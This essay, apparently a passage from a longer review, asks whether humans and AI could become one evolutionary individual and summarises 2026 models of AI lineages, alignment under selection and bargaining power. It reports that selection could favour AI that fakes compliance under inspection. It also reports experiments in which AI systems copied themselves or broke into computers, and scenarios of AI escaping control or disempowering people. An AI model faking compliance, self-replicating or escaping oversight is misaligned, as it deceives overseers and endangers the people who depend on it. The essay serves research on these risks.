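Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for becoming one evolutionary individual with humans. Persistent AI would come close if institutions allowed people to have children only if paired with a particular AI system. People's fitness would then depend on the AI, but there would still be no lineage of human–AI composites.

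### Whether human–AI composites would evolve

To meet Rainey's conditions, human-AI composites would have to differ from one another, produce new composites that resemble them, and produce more or fewer of them because of those differences. Dependence alone would not meet these conditions.

Language is a difficult case for the argument that inherited AI could create a new evolutionary individual. Children usually learn language from their parents, it varies between communities, and people depend on it. Yet Rainey lists it among the things that reshaped human evolution without creating a new individual. Inherited AI is said to differ because it would belong to the system of inheritance that links parents and offspring. But AI would not be in the human genome either, and most children acquire their parents' language more reliably than they would acquire an AI system. The argument needs a clearer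 reason for treating the two differently.

Today's AI services meet the conditions poorly. Many customers use the same few models, so one person's AI differs from another's mainly in its settings and stored conversations. A provider can replace a model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A child can also switch to a different company's service. Rainey notes that families already hand down devices, subscriptions and data, but counts this as cultural transmission.

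People and AI also reproduce at very different speeds. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, estimate that 25 to 120 rounds of AI training and release fit into one human generation. A child would therefore probably inherit a record of how its parents used AI, but use it with a model they never had. Selection between families would be slow. At 25 to 30 years per generation, a type of human-AI composite with a 10 per cent advantage would need 1,200 to 1,440 years to grow from 1 per cent to half of the population.

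Businesses could change faster. They vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce, and Rainey suggests that AI could enable them to. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, someone could copy the system into a new setting, where it would recruit new staff and run a similar company. Competition would then favour the companies that produced the most descendants like themselves, and might favour staff who followed the AI's instructions.

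Franchises already copy their routines from one outlet to the next, so AI would mainly make the copies more exact and easier to produce. The staff would still have children outside the company and could leave it. Such companies might evolve by natural selection as a population, but they would not meet West and colleagues' stricter definition, in which the parts can reproduce only within the larger unit.

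Reproducing together would not give a person and an AI a single mind either. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks, as a separate question, what further organisation a composite would need to become a cognitive individual.

### Wild and domesticated AI

A partnership with replicating AI requires AI lineages that reproduce by themselves. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that people might lose control of such lineages. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the goals of selection and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They regard the collapse of human society as one possible outcome of uncontrolled evolution, which would be a conflict between the human and AI lineages rather than a merger.

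The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks today's AI is firmly in a breeder scenario. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he equates breeder scenarios with domestication and ecosystem scenarios with going feral. The test is who controls reproduction. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains that house cats are only partly domesticated by that standard, because most of them roam unsupervised.

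In a letter published in July 2026, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but said Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated "how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime". In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that even breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss rare, catastrophic failures.

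Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. But a developer who misjudges a model may release thousands of copies with the same fault, while a breeder who misjudges a dog has one dangerous animal.

Müller and colleagues also argue that deception gives AI leverage over people and could help it gain the ability to replicate. Boudry counters that a deployed language model has nothing to gain or lose by deceiving people, because its future spread does not depend on it. But developers choose which models to keep partly by how the models behave in tests, so selection could favour a model that only appears to behave well.

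A calculation by Lo and Zhao shows how this could happen. Suppose genuine compliance reduces an AI's reproduction by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 per cent, and escaping human control by 20 per cent, and inspectors misjudge one system in ten. Compliance then does best only if failing inspection removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of a system's copies. Weaker penalties favour AI that ignores people's wishes, while stronger ones favour faking because compliant systems sometimes fail inspection by mistake.

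The evidence that AI is close to escaping is mixed. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers to make copies. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 AI agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These cases show that AI can get around human restrictions. A feral lineage would also have to keep finding computers to run on, and its copies would have to differ in ways that affected how well they spread. Müller and colleagues accept that the copying seen so far is not a result of evolution.

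Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Regulators could enforce such rules only if they could recognise when a system had become capable of evolving. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore call for measurable thresholds.

### When natural selection favours helping people

If AI depends on people, natural selection might favour AI that helps them. Two papers from November 2026 use mathematical models to examine whether such dependence would keep the relationship good for people. Both treat people and AI as separate parties, so neither tests whether they could become one evolutionary individual.

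In the model by Lo and Zhao, the copies of an AI system share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable them all. Such a failure occurs with probability p in each round of training and release. An aligned copy uses a fraction c of its resources to serve people, while a self-directed copy uses all of its resources to make more copies. After a failure, people restore each aligned copy with probability s and each self-directed copy with probability 1 − s.

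Alignment therefore works like insurance. It slows a lineage's growth in normal rounds but saves more of its copies after a failure. If restoration is the only reward people offer, the lineage with the fastest long-run growth has this share of aligned copies:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

Here a is the AI's capacity to restore itself divided by people's capacity to restore it. The formula applies when s is above one half, and a negative result means selection favours no alignment.

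Suppose that failures occur in 2 per cent of rounds and that alignment uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources. If people never misjudge a copy and the AI cannot restore itself, f is 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. If the AI can restore itself a tenth as well as people can, f falls to about 0.1. Once it can do so about a fifth as well, f reaches zero, so AI can lose the incentive to help people long before it can do without them.

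Human mistakes have a similar effect. With the same values of p and c, selection favours some alignment only if people judge copies correctly more than about 86 per cent of the time, even if the AI cannot restore itself. If people restored all copies equally often, alignment would put a lineage at a disadvantage without getting it restored more often than its rivals. Checking AI systems also takes effort, and people who leave it to others may benefit just as much.

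Even if selection favours some alignment, that may not be enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned AI speeds human population growth, that self-directed AI slows it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more common. In one set of simulations, lasting human growth required an aligned share above 0.32. When AI could restore itself, the outcome depended on when failures happened to occur. The human population achieved lasting growth within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

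In another simulation, AI could not restore itself, and people did not die out even though the aligned share was only 0.20. As the human population fell, people could restore less AI, so each failure destroyed more of it. The harm from AI then declined and the population recovered. In this model, AI that depends completely on people for restoration can never drive them to extinction.

That protection depends on assuming that the human population grows when AI is scarce and that the harm AI can do has an upper limit. Lo and Zhao also assume the harm rather than deriving it from anything specific that AI does. They present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

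### When AI gains nothing from an exchange

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models people and AI as bargaining over how to divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive only if people get enough to maintain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it uses. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction θ of the full level. This fraction measures the AI's independence from people, ranging from 0, where it can produce nothing without them, to 1, where it does not need them.

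In one version of the model, AI triples what people can produce with the same resources, so they need a third of all resources to be as well off as they were without AI. Suppose the AI does not care about people and would produce 100 units if it had all the resources and worked at full productivity.

- If θ is 0.5, the AI can produce 50 units without people. If it gives them 40 per cent of the resources in return for their cooperation, it produces 60. People also do better than before AI, so both sides gain.
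- If θ is 0.8, the AI can produce 80 units without people. Giving them a third of the resources would reduce its output to about 67, so it would refuse. The most it would give them is 20 per cent, which would leave them about 29 per cent worse off than before AI.

In this example, if θ is above two thirds, no bargain can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other. Making the AI ten times as productive would not change this limit, because its output would be ten times as high both with people and without them.

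People can end up worse off well before the limit. When Mohseni let the AI's bargaining power and people's losses from a failed bargain rise with the AI's independence, people fell below their earlier level once θ reached about 0.34. The AI still needed them, but it could offer them worse terms.

Once the AI no longer needs people, they keep their earlier standard of living only if the AI cares about them or they can penalize it for refusing them. If the AI's goals can absorb unlimited resources, the weight it would have to give human welfare to maintain that standard approaches the maximum as it becomes more capable.

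These conclusions assume that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. If new tasks keep appearing that only people can do, the exchange could continue. Exchange could also work up to a θ of 0.9 if AI made resources ten times as productive for people instead of three, because people would then need only a tenth of the total. An AI with limited goals might also end the partnership but leave people with what they already had, so they would be no worse off than before.

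### Institutions that need fewer people

Some AI may remain a tool with no goals of its own. In that case, the other party in Mohseni's bargain is the group of people who control it. Those people may come to need everyone else less, even if AI never escapes human control.

In *Gradual disempowerment*, which Mohseni summarises, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human work and thought. If AI takes over that work, they argue, this reason to serve people disappears. Mohseni compares this to evidence that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. Boudry's objection that AI wants nothing does not answer this argument, because officials and managers could replace people with AI one task at a time for ordinary reasons such as cost.

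One reply is that people will remain useful. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that the total amount of AI is limited, so most people may still have well-paid work even if AI is better at everything. Smith allows an exception if running more AI becomes a more profitable use of the energy that people need. Mohseni adds that people must contribute not just something but more than it costs to maintain their standard of living.

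Another reply is that law can protect people whose work nobody needs. The economist Robin Hanson suggests that people could live on income from what they own, as retired people do now. Pensions are good evidence that institutions also support people whose labour they do not need. But so far, people have enforced the laws that protect pensions. If AI took over enforcement, the protection would depend on how the AI behaved or who controlled it.

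Even if AI still needed some people, others might have no leverage. In Mohseni's example, 5 per cent of the population controls the computing that AI depends on. This group stays above its earlier standard of living until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI does not care about it at all. The rest of the population needs the AI to care about them at a much lower θ. This result assumes that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose if bargaining fails.

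### Which side can leave

The body cells and germ cells of *Volvox carteri* need each other, so neither can leave. AI currently depends on people more than they depend on it, because people build its chips, supply its electricity and repair it, while humanity as a whole could still grow food and raise children without it. If people lost the skills and systems they needed to work without AI, and AI became able to maintain itself, only AI could leave the partnership.

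A partner can be replaced even if it does its job as well as before. Mohseni cites the lost mitochondria of *Monocercomonoides* alongside the horses and mules of the United States. Most of the horses and mules disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, though the animals could pull as well as ever.

Rainey warns that people could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Selection on a human–AI composite would not favour people just because they had created AI. But most cells keep their mitochondria because they need them, and people could remain essential only while AI needed something from them. Both of the November models predict that this need will weaken. If it did, the composite might break up before it became an individual.

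An AI could also separate from the people who use it more easily than a mitochondrion can from its cell. A mitochondrion normally reproduces only inside a cell, so it depends on the cell's survival. Anyone who has an AI system's weights can run a copy on another computer, without the family or business that used the original. An AI that parents passed on to their children could therefore spread outside families, and selection might favour the versions that spread fastest over those that helped families most. To tie the AI's reproduction to their own, people would need a rule against copying it in any other way, and some means of enforcing that rule.
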